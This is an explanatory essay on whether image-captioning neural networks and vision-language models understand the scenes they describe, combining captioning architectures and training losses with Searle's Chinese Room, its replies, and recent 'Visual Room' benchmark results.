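# Does a neural network that describes images correctly understand the scenes it describes?

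## How a network turns an image into a sentence, and what understanding could mean

Image captioning means producing a sentence that describes an image. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, have done this since about 2014. Given a photograph of a rider at the edge of the sea, such a network may correctly output "a man riding a horse along a beach". Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers disagree about whether the network then understands the scene. Some hold that the sentence is about a man and a horse only because people read it that way. Others hold that a system fully understands the scene if it can describe it, answer questions about it and predict what happens next. Several of their arguments depend on how the network gets from pixels to words.

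### The encoder and decoder of 2014

According to *Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning* (2018), early captioning programs ran object detectors over the image, selected some of the detected objects, and built a sentence around them with rules, templates or a simple language model. For the beach photograph, a detector might return "person" and "horse", and a template would supply the rest of the sentence.

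*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced the stages with a single trainable system. It adapted a method from machine translation in which, for example, one network encodes a French sentence as a list of numbers and a second network turns the list into English. In place of the first network, it used a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image and combines the results into larger and larger patterns. This network, already trained to classify photographs, reduces the whole image to one fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. The second network receives no other information about the photograph.

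The second network, the decoder, keeps a memory that it updates at every step. For the beach photograph, the image vector enters the memory once, before any word. A start marker follows, and the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If it outputs "a", that word becomes the next input, and the decoder assigns a new set of probabilities. This repeats until the decoder outputs a stop marker. The Google team kept the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step, because keeping only the single best word each time gave somewhat worse captions. Feeding in the image vector at every step also gave worse results, because the network fitted noise in the training images.

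Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, used a similar decoder, but they also wanted to know which words go with which parts of a picture. A detector proposed 19 regions, to which they added the whole image. One network turned each region into a vector *v*, and another turned each word, in the context of its sentence, into a vector *s* of the same length. The dot product of *v* and *s* measures how well region and word fit. To score a sentence against an image, they took the best-fitting region for each word and added up the results:

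score(image, sentence) = Σ over words *t* of max over regions *i* of (*vᵢ* · *sₜ*)

Training pushed the score of each true pair above the scores of mismatched pairs by a fixed margin. No label marked which box held the horse, but the network learned to match the word "horse" to horse-shaped regions because doing so raised the scores of true pairs. Soon afterwards, in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Zemel, Bengio and colleagues built captioning networks with attention, which lets the decoder weight different parts of the image as it produces the caption.

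These first systems often reused sentences from their training data. The top caption from the 2014 Google model appeared word for word in its training set 80% of the time, and the top caption from Karpathy and Fei-Fei's model did so about 60% of the time. Karpathy and Fei-Fei's network still did better than a program they tested that copied the caption of the most similar training photograph. The network scored 66.0 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and the copying program scored 38.3. The network also produced "man in black shirt is playing a guitar", which appeared in no training caption, although each half of the sentence appeared there dozens of times. Recombining familiar phrases to fit a new picture in this way goes only modestly beyond retrieval.

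Scores for matching reference sentences were a poor guide even to the quality of a caption, let alone to whether a model understood the scene. On BLEU-4, which counts short runs of words shared with human captions, the 2014 Google model scored 27.7 and people scored 21.7. But when human raters judged captions for one set of photographs on a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the model's an average of 2.37 and people's an average of 3.89. These figures don't show how well current models perform.

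### The training loss

During training the network receives a photograph *I* together with a caption *S* that a person wrote for it. The loss is a number that says how badly the network predicted that caption, and training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers it. Vinyals and colleagues used the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct words:

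*L*(*I*, *S*) = − Σ ln *p*(*Sₜ* | *I*, *S₁*, …, *Sₜ₋₁*)

At each step the decoder receives the correct earlier words, whatever it would have output itself. So by the time it has to predict "horse" it has the photograph and also "a man riding a". If it gives "horse" a probability of 0.6, that word adds −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 the word adds about 3.0. Here is the whole sentence, with invented probabilities:

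| Correct word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| man | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| riding | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| horse | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| along | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| beach | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| (end of sentence) | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total is about 5.6. With "horse" at 0.05 it would be about 8.1.

The largest entry is for "along", and it has little to do with seeing. Suppose the network gave most of its probability at that point to "on". "A man riding a horse on a beach" is just as true of the photograph, but this annotator wrote "along", so the loss is higher. The loss falls when the network's predictions match the words people choose to describe pictures, so training favors true captions only because people mostly write true ones.

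The loss also doesn't depend on where a probability comes from. After "a man riding a", English text alone makes "horse" a fair guess, along with "wave" and "bike". Researchers call such an expectation a language prior. It comes from the wording and the model's training text, whatever the image shows. A network that gives "horse" a probability of 0.6 mostly because of the preceding words has the same loss, 0.51, as one that does so because of the animal in the picture.

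The captioning objective gives a network some reason to learn how the parts of a scene relate, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, a review by the cognitive scientist Trott, describes a hypothesis about why networks trained on a different but related objective may not learn these relations. In contrastive training, a network learns to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch. The other captions usually describe quite different scenes, so the network can pick ours by registering a man, a horse and a beach, without telling whether he is riding the horse or leading it. Prepositions that would spell out such relations also appear in only about 0.2% of the training captions. The captioning loss is stricter because it scores the word "riding" separately, but "riding" is a good guess for any picture with a man and a horse in it. Still,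 some photographs show men leading horses along beaches, and over enough of them, a network that can tell the two apart will reach a lower loss than one that guesses.

Training on captions doesn't directly reward a network for learning what captions leave out. When Karpathy and Fei-Fei asked people to label regions of pictures, the labels included "heating vent", "belt buckle" and "chimney", which people rarely mention when they sum up a whole picture in one sentence. Similarly, few captions of a man riding a horse mention that the horse is holding him up.

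### Patches, tokens and large language models

Most current systems are vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. The 2014 decoder learned English from captions. A VLM instead starts from a large language model, a network that has already learned to continue text from a huge amount of writing, and gives it images in a form it can process. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

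The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. For an image of height *H* and width *W* and patches *p* pixels on a side, *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) gives the number of vectors as (*H*/*p*) × (*W*/*p*). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3, which divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, making a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and the connector converts the resulting 256 vectors, called visual tokens, to the width that the language model uses for words. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so the horse in our photograph might take up thirty tokens and the rider's hat one.

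The language model then receives one sequence of visual and word tokens and predicts the next word. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write its objective as the same product of word-by-word probabilities that the 2014 systems used, each now conditional on the visual tokens, the user's prompt and the earlier words. Only text counts towards the loss, so the network never has to predict a visual token, and this objective does not directly test whether it could fill in a hidden part of the picture.

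Captions are only part of the training. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training the connector alone first, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, and then all three parts together on more than two trillion tokens of mixed text, images and video. Later stages used worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers. An argument that starts from "it only learned to predict captions" therefore fits the systems of 2014 better than it fits Qwen3-VL. The Qwen Team also had another of their models rewrite the text found with web images into fuller descriptions, so many of the sentences did not come directly from a person. Anyone who thinks that a network's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text has to account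 for the model in between.

Some recent models have no separate image encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each to a token with a single matrix multiplication. In October 2026, Harwath and colleagues tested how early text affects image processing in this model. They used 797 photographs, each preceded by blank text, its correct caption, or captions from other photographs. Through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, the image tokens stayed nearly the same whichever text came first. After that they diverged quickly. In Inkling-Small, a second encoder-free model, the text had almost no effect up to layer 10 of 42 and only a slight one afterwards. Training had evidently recreated a stage of image processing that the designers had removed. The division between encoding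 a picture and putting it into words therefore doesn't depend solely on how engineers assemble these systems, although this leaves open what the encoded picture amounts to.

### Four questions about one caption

"Does it understand?" runs together at least four questions, and the beach photograph can pull them apart.

Whether a caption is true depends only on the caption and the scene. A program that prints "a man riding a horse along a beach" for every image will be right when the image shows that scene.

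The image did not cause that program's caption. A natural way to check whether an image caused a caption is to change the picture, for example by replacing the horse with a camel, and see whether the caption changes too. A true caption can fail this check. A false caption can also pass it, as when a network outputs "donkey" because the horse in the image is small and grey.

A caption may be about the scene only for the people who read it, and mean nothing to the network that produced it. The network would then be like a car's fuel gauge, though far more complex. The gauge's reading is usually true, and the petrol in the tank causes it, but most people would say that the reading means something only to the driver.

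Understanding a scene could mean grasping how the things in it relate, which someone could fail to do even while naming every object correctly. Here, the man sits on the horse, the horse carries him, the sand supports them both, and if the horse stopped suddenly, he would pitch forward.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes even when the answer to an earlier one is no. If someone glimpses the rider at dusk and mistakes the horse for a donkey, their description is false, but it is still about the scene, and they still understand how riding works.

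### Intentionality

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. It has no special connection with intending to do things. A memory of riding and a fear of horses have intentionality, just as an intention to go riding does. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes the feature that puzzled him. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a person can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Similarly, if a network outputs "a man riding a horse" for a photograph of an empty beach, the sentence describes a horse even though there is no horse for it to describe. A theory that explains intentionality only by what caused the words will have trouble with such cases, because no horse in the picture caused them.

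Brentano also held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, points out that the second claim immediately looks wrong, because words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but have no minds. The usual defence distinguishes original intentionality, which a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which something has only because someone interprets it or uses it to mean something. A line on a map stands for a river because mapmakers and readers treat it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts pictures and signposts in the same class, which would include the photograph itself.

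One well-developed theory explains the derived meaning of words in two steps. What an expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean by it, and what a speaker means depends on the beliefs the speaker intends to produce in an audience. This easily fits a caption written by a person, but it is unclear who the speaker of a network's caption is. Still, the caption is in English, and "horse" means horse in English whoever or whatever prints it. So the caption has at least derived intentionality, which hardly anyone denies. The dispute is about whether the states inside the network that led to the caption have intentionality of their own. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following rules, is the best-known argument that they do not.

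Philosophers who think original intentionality can be explained have proposed several theories, and Speaks lists the main ones. An internal state might be about horses because horses cause it, because it occurred along with horses while the creature was learning, because its biological function is to occur when horses are present, or because the laws of nature connect it with horses in some more particular way. The choice of theory matters a good deal for a network, because a vector that reliably occurred with pictured horses during training looks like a candidate under a learning theory but has no obvious place in one that requires a biological function.

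### A system, a target and an account of understanding

The fourth question, about grasp, needs different tools. The most useful come from Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in an interdisciplinary review called *Machine understanding*. Without defending a view of their own, they ask anyone who claims that a machine does or does not understand to specify what understands what, in the form "S understands T", and then to say what "understands" means.

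S is the system, which may be a whole class, such as VLMs in general, or one trained model with its weights fixed. It may also be a model with tools, such as one for enlarging part of the photograph, or a model together with its human user. A failure by one trained model from 2023 doesn't prove that the whole class has a limit, which matters because most published tests lag behind the models in use. T is the target, which might be this scene, horses, or the English word "riding". Evidence that a model understands one of these may not show that it understands the others.

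There are two core accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or processes. The favourite candidate is a world model, which preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. In our case, something inside the network would have to represent the man as on the horse and the horse as on the sand, and the network's answers would have to depend on it. A representation that the network didn't use would not be enough. We would hardly credit someone with understanding gravity if they kept misapplying Newton's law, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain. On an ability-based account, understanding means being able to do certain things, such as describe the scene, answer questions about it, and say what would change if the horse bolted. It is hard, however, to tell which ability a handful of correct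 answers reveals. Both accounts allow for degrees of understanding, which can deepen by resting on more basic principles or by extending to more kinds of task.

Two further requirements are optional. The first is that the representation or ability must have come about through the right causal connection with its target. The requirement is appealing in the case of a classifier whose only output for a strawberry is a class number, because its training history is the obvious place to look for what the number stands for. Question three, about aboutness, fits most naturally under this requirement. The second is experience, so a system that has never felt or seen anything would not count as understanding, whatever its abilities. Chen and colleagues note that in debates about AI, experience mostly comes up when someone wants to rule out machine understanding or reject the requirement, and that there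 is no accepted way to measure it.

The most important distinction in the review is between performance that constitutes understanding and performance that is evidence of it. Crossing the line first constitutes winning a race, while a fast time in training is only evidence that a runner will win. If understanding is an ability, then the right pattern of answers about the beach, over a wide enough range of questions, is understanding. But the same answers are only evidence if understanding depends on internal structure, because a network could give them without having that structure. Two scientists can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether a look-up table that outscores a formula understands falling objects any better. Chen and colleagues also imagine four scientists who argue over whether an AI system understands anxiety, citing its internal representations, its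 test results, its training history, and its experience or lack of it, and who are answering different questions unless they say which account of understanding they hold.

In practice, even believers in the ability-based account treat a single test as evidence, because researchers care about scenes in general and use the thousand photographs in a benchmark to draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a VLM answered every question about riders in the benchmark correctly by using a shortcut, such as assuming that any man near a horse is riding it. A defender of the model-based account would withdraw the claim that the VLM understood riding. A defender of the ability-based account would say that the ability was narrower than it looked, and would test the VLM on photographs of men leading horses to learn how narrow. For most purposes, then, both would want the same experiment. They would disagree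 only about a system whose shortcut worked on every photograph anyone could devise, and "shortcut" would probably no longer be the right word for what that system was doing.

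## The view that computation alone cannot produce understanding

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves that out. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

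In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that these programs understood nothing about restaurants, and that no better program would either. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that its program also explains how people understand. He did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

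### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and later a third, with rules for handing certain characters back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, where he knows what words such as "hamburger" mean. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

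He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but they are all in the paper:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols that the machine tells apart by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. What makes a belief the belief that it is raining is what it is about, and people can express that one belief in any number of differently shaped sentences.
3. Form does not suffice for content. The man carries out the whole program, and the symbols still mean nothing to him.
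4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for a state with intentionality, and therefore never enough for understanding.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which a believer in strong AI would deny, and the room is the evidence for it. The words "by itself" also matter, because Searle holds that machines can think, since brains are machines. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says that he understands French less well than English, and German less well still, but that the computer's understanding is zero.

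The argument extends easily to our photograph. The man could be given the weights of a vision-language model and instructions for multiplying and adding. He would receive the photograph as numbers, do the arithmetic, and hand out Chinese characters that mean "a man riding a horse along a beach". Nobody wrote the weights as rules about horses, but a digital computer runs the network by doing arithmetic that a patient person could do on paper, so the first premise fits the network as well as Schank's script. Better captions would not weaken the argument, because the man's answers in the original story are already perfect.

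### The systems reply

The most common objection to the Chinese room argument is that the system as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters. Likewise, perhaps a captioning network understands the beach photograph even though no single multiplication inside it does.

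Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man now contains the entire system and still understands no Chinese. Searle also objects that the only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right outputs, when the dispute is about whether right outputs are enough for understanding. By that standard, he thinks, his stomach would also understand things, since it processes information at some level of description.

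The memorising story leaves open whether some part of the man understands Chinese even if he doesn't, because parts of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports the philosopher Jack Copeland's example of modules in our brains that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who catch cricket balls couldn't solve a tensor equation. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the program would be more like two people in one head. If questioners ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the man's height and breakfast play no part in producing the answers. The answers aren't about him, so if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone else. Daniel Dennett, whose own account of understanding starts from abilities, complained in The New York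 Review of Books that Searle's remark about "bits of paper" showed he had misunderstood the reply.

This shows only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. It gives no positive reason to think that the system does. People who think that understanding consists in abilities will accept good outputs over a wide enough range as reason enough. Everyone else needs some further fact about the system, and an obvious candidate is a connection between its symbols and the things they are supposed to be about.

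### A camera on the room

Schank's programs received only text, but a captioning network receives a picture, so the objection to Searle's argument that fits it best is what he calls the robot reply. In this reply, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen, made or eaten them. A computer with a body might learn what its symbols stand for in the same way.

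Searle first observes that people who give the robot reply tacitly abandon strong AI, because by adding causal relations with the outside world they concede that understanding is more than formal symbol manipulation. He then argues that these additions don't produce understanding. He imagines the man and his room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. In Searle's view, the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output reaches the man as digits on a ticker tape.

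The tape for our photograph would hold 2,408,448 numbers if the image were 896 by 896 pixels, the size that Gemma 3 uses, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The man works through the numbers and hands out his characters without knowing that the photograph shows a beach. It is less clear that he is right to take the numbers as only more symbols.

The Chinese character for "horse" stands for horses by convention. Chinese speakers could have used it for camels, and if the characters for "horse" and "camel" were swapped throughout the rule book and the questions, the man would not notice. The pixel values are connected to the horse physically rather than by convention, because light bouncing off the horse into a lens produced them. If the horse had stood further to the left, or had not been there, different numbers would have come off the tape. Neighbouring numbers in the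 grid also record neighbouring parts of the view, so the grid preserves the layout of the scene.

A curious man could use this to start learning Chinese. He could rule a sheet of paper into small squares, shade each one according to its number, and see a man on a horse. After a few thousand sheets, he could start matching the characters he hands out to the things in the pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane made a related point about the original story. He thought that if Searle followed the rules and also began acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant.

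A defender of Searle has a good answer to the shaded squares. Shading is not in the rules. The man would be using his own eyes and a knowledge of horses that he brought into the room with him, and the program works without either. Some simple algebra supports this. The version of Gemma 4 that has no separate image encoder multiplies each patch of pixels, *x*, by a matrix *W* to produce a token. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels within every patch in the same way, which amounts to multiplying *x* by a permutation matrix *P*, and then rearranges the columns of *W* to match. The token stays the same:

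(*WP*ᵀ)(*Px*) = *Wx*

Every later step also stays the same, and so does the caption, but the man who shades in his squares now gets a blotchy mess. The program evidently works even when the numbers don't look like a picture, though a picture is what would have helped the man. The source of the numbers makes no difference to the caption either. A file from a camera and an identical file from an image generator lead to the same caption, although only one of them has a real horse behind it. Searle is right at least that the program alone doesn't connect the word "horse" with any horse.

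Despite the shuffling, however, the numbers still depend on the scene. If the horse is taken away, they change, and the caption can change with them. This dependence is a causal relation between the numbers and a horse, while form, in the sense of the first premise, includes only the symbols' shapes and the rules for handling them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends the Chinese Room against the systems reply, but in *Harnad responds* he disagrees with Searle here and writes that causal interaction with the objects "is not just syntax any more". If so, an argument about programs by themselves can't show that a program with this connection lacks understanding. Searle's own first observation about the robot reply suggests the same conclusion.

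The remaining argument is that the man inside the robot understands nothing, which is weak evidence that the robot doesn't understand. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, replied in 1980 that a man sitting in the robot's head may simply be the wrong kind of causal link between its symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. The man is also badly placed to report on anything but himself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we ask the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers "I see you!" If we telephoned the man and asked him the same question, he would complain about seeing the same four walls.

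Image-describing networks also differ from the programs Searle discussed in 1980 in where their rules come from. Searle says that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. That was plausible for Schank's programs, since people had put the restaurant script into them. But nobody wrote a rule linking certain patterns of pixels to "horse". Training on photographs of real horses adjusted the network's weights until they linked the two, so horses had some part in shaping the rules that the man in Searle's room follows. He can follow the rules without understanding them wherever they came from. Causal theories of reference address whether the origin of the rules affects what the words refer to.

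Still, dependence on the scene isn't enough for understanding. A hoofprint in the sand and a photograph both depend on the horse, but neither understands anything. Dependence alone also makes it hard to see how a system could be wrong. If a small grey horse causes a network to output "donkey", the state that led to the word depended on a horse, yet we want to say the network was wrong. A theory of content has to explain how such errors are possible, and the network's causal link to the scene through a camera doesn't explain this.

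A captioning network can also do much less than the robot in the reply, which could walk about, hammer nails and eat. The network usually receives a file that somebody else chose, and it can't turn the camera or walk round the horse. Harnad sets a far higher standard, a robot whose whole behaviour in the world is indistinguishable from ours. Even then, he is unsure whether the robot's states would have meaning of their own or only a stronger form of the meaning that we read into a book. The camera does weaken Searle's case by connecting the network to the scene, but it takes another argument to show that the network understands the scene.

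### Brain simulation and causal powers

In the brain simulator reply, a program copies the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Denying that the machine understands Chinese would then seem to mean denying that the speaker does. Searle finds this an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, because the appeal of their theory was that we could study the mind without studying the brain. He then has the man operate water pipes instead of symbols. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man looks up which valves to turn to produce the Chinese answers. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and lack the causal properties that let a brain produce intentional states.

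This answer relies on our sense that plumbing can't understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it no longer relies only on what the man can tell us about himself. In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged this kind of intuition with a story about a person who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong to connect light with electromagnetism. The room stays dark because no arm can wave a magnet nearly fast enough to produce visible light. The man with the captioning network is also far too slow. If the network has 4 billion weights and each token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, then at one multiplication a second he needs about 127 years for a single token, and it's hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuitions about such a process.

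The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation, because they saw the brain as a network that transforms vectors rather than a device that applies rules to sentence-like symbols. A captioning network also transforms vectors, though it is far from a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain. On their view, some of the objections to Schank's programs therefore don't apply to it, but Searle's view implies that they all still do, because the computer carries out the transformations as formal steps.

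Searle instead holds that understanding is a biological phenomenon, as dependent on its causes as lactation or photosynthesis. He takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. Since he thinks running a program is not sufficient, he infers that brains don't produce intentionality just by running one. He also infers that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this consequence trivial. It is trivial if "equal" means only "enough to produce intentionality", but then we can't use it to tell whether the chips that run a captioning network have such powers. If "equal" means something more specific about neurons or their chemistry, the consequence doesn't follow, because something without those features might also be sufficient for intentionality. Searle regards it as an empirical question whether Martians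 with brains made of different stuff might have intentionality. He is much surer that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, but he doesn't identify the property they lack.

Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The comparison works only if understanding is like rain in this respect, but simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A program that simulates adding really adds, and one that simulates captioning produces real captions. Searle accepts something like this for his desk adding machine, which he says can calculate but has no intentionality. So the comparison with rain restates his view that understanding belongs with physical processes, and gives someone who groups it with calculation no reason to change their mind.

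Zenon Pylyshyn posed a harder problem for Searle. He imagined surgeons replacing a brain's cells, one by one, with chips that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The patient goes on talking about horses and beaches just as before. If only the original biology has the right powers, then at some point the patient stops meaning anything by the words, although nobody could hear the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the patient would notice, and if so, when. Searle could answer that the chips might happen to have the right powers. But then the chips in a computer might have them too, and he would need to say what distinguishes the two cases.

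### Whether understanding requires experience

Searle's 1980 paper is about intentionality and says little about consciousness. He later defended what Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, describe as an internal relation between having content and being at least potentially conscious. The relation requires only potential consciousness because a sleeping person can still believe that horses have four legs. Thirty years after the 1980 paper, Searle was summarising its conclusion as the claim that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument doesn't directly support this shift.

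Harnad holds that a thought, such as the thought that the cat is on the mat, gets its meaning entirely from what it is like to think it. Sentences in a book lack this subjective quality, so their intentionality is only derived. He also argues that the Chinese Room argument depends completely on this quality. We accept the man's word that he doesn't understand Chinese, and he says so because he has nothing in mind when he writes the characters. By contrast, someone who looks at our photograph and says "horse" has something in mind. If Harnad is right, a network without experiences doesn't understand the photograph, and adding a camera or body wouldn't change that unless it also gave the network experiences.

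Fodor and Lepore think that Searle has very little support for the principle. They report that his only defense is that he can't think of anything else that could separate original intentionality from an imitation. Other philosophers have suggested other candidates, including causes, learning history and biological function. These proposals may all fail, but someone would have to show that they do.

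Experience and understanding also don't always seem to match. When we say that dogs and toddlers understand some words, it isn't clear that we are making any claim about their hidden experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who hears the question "what's the sum of 5 and 7", answers 12, and has the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determined what the person understood, they misunderstood the question but still answered it correctly. It seems more natural to say that they understood it and had a strange experience. People also often feel that they understand something when they don't, as when they are sure they know how a bicycle works until they try to draw one.

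Philosophers also discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. On the experience view, a zombie neighbour who gave us accurate directions to the beach would understand neither the question nor the answer, and we could never find out. Harnad accepts this, saying that no test can guarantee the presence of a mind, not even one that requires a system to match us down to the details of the brain. The view could still be true, since there may be facts that nobody can check. But on this view no research on captions could settle whether a network understands, and the dispute over the beach photograph would become a dispute over whether the network is conscious. The bicycle case suggests separating the question of understanding from that of consciousness, since someone can ask whether a network grasps that the horse is carrying the man without first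 settling whether it feels anything.

### The Visual Room

In 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers applied Searle's argument to images. In *Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025) imagine an operator in a sealed room full of manuals for describing shapes, colours, objects and facial expressions. When a picture comes in, the operator follows the manuals to record everything in it, then sends out a description or a judgement such as "this is sarcasm". People outside think the room understands the pictures and even what their makers meant by them, but the operator understands neither.

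Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Room 2.0*, built a benchmark on this idea in November 2025. They took 350 posts from forums on Reddit for sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic material. Each post had an image and some text, and each came with six questions, which made 2,100 in all. Half of the questions tested what they call perception and half what they call cognition, at three levels each. They tested GPT-5, o1, GPT-4V, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4V-Plus, Qwen-VL-Max, Doubao-vision Pro, Qwen 2.5 VL-7B and DeepSeek VL-7B. The mean scores, in percent, were as follows:

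| Level | Perception, with examples | Score | Cognition, with examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Colours, shapes | 85.3 | Entailment, actions | 82.3 |
| Middle | Objects, printed text | 82.9 | Emotion, sarcasm, humour | 69.9 |
| High | Describing the scene | 69.0 | Causes, intentions, social relations | 61.2 |
| Mean | | 79.1 | | 71.1 |

Li and colleagues then looked only at posts for which a model had answered every perception question correctly. The models still failed 28.6% of the cognition questions. Li and colleagues conclude that seeing is not understanding, and that cognition does not depend causally on perception.

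The second conclusion goes too far. Perfect perception hardly helped, since the models failed 28.9% of the cognition questions over all the posts. But "perfect" here means three acceptable answers about an image, and a joke can depend on a detail that none of those answers covered. The same researchers found that most models did better on the hard cognition questions after answering the perception questions, in some cases by as much as 15%, which is difficult to explain if perception contributes nothing.

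The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give no human score, and their annotators' agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, suggests that people would not all give the same answers either. A single sentence can also involve both perception and cognition as they define them. "A man riding a horse along a beach" is a scene description, which counts as perception, but recognising the action of riding counts as cognition. In a separate comparison of Qwen3-VL models, accuracy on cognition rose from 65% to 75% as the models grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. All these models had appeared by November 2025, so the scores don't show how well the models in use in December 2026 would do.

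Even a large and lasting gap would not support Searle's Chinese room argument, which is that a system could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. Searle claims that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. The models would be just as likely to fail 28.6% of the questions if this claim were false as if it were true, so by Bayes's rule the result doesn't change the claim's probability. Anyone who counts the failures as evidence for the claim would have to count a perfect score as evidence against it, even though the argument already allows for a perfect score without understanding.

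The first Visual Room paper has the same problem, more obviously. Its imaginary operator judges sarcasm correctly, but Zhang and colleagues cite as support their finding that real models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, misjudged sarcasm 17.1% of the time even after describing the scene correctly.

Searle did allow behaviour some weight as evidence. He said we would find it rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing else about it. We would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. We already know that programs produce the answers of these ten models, so on his view their benchmark results are not evidence of understanding. Li and colleagues distinguish describing a picture from working out what someone meant by it, and accept that the models do the first fairly well.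 Searle would not treat this as a difference in understanding, because the man in the Chinese Room could give correct captions and correct verdicts about sarcasm without understanding either.

The failures are still evidence about the models' abilities. In one example, GPT-5 recognised a cheerful dog and the joyful tone of the dialogue in a comic, but missed that the events made the comic sad. On an ability-based account, this is a real gap in GPT-5's understanding of the comic, and a later model might close it.

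## The view that applying a label is not yet describing

Searle's argument applies equally to a network that can only output captions and to one that can discuss the photograph for an hour, because both run programs. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a reason to treat them differently. In *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* (1957), he held that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

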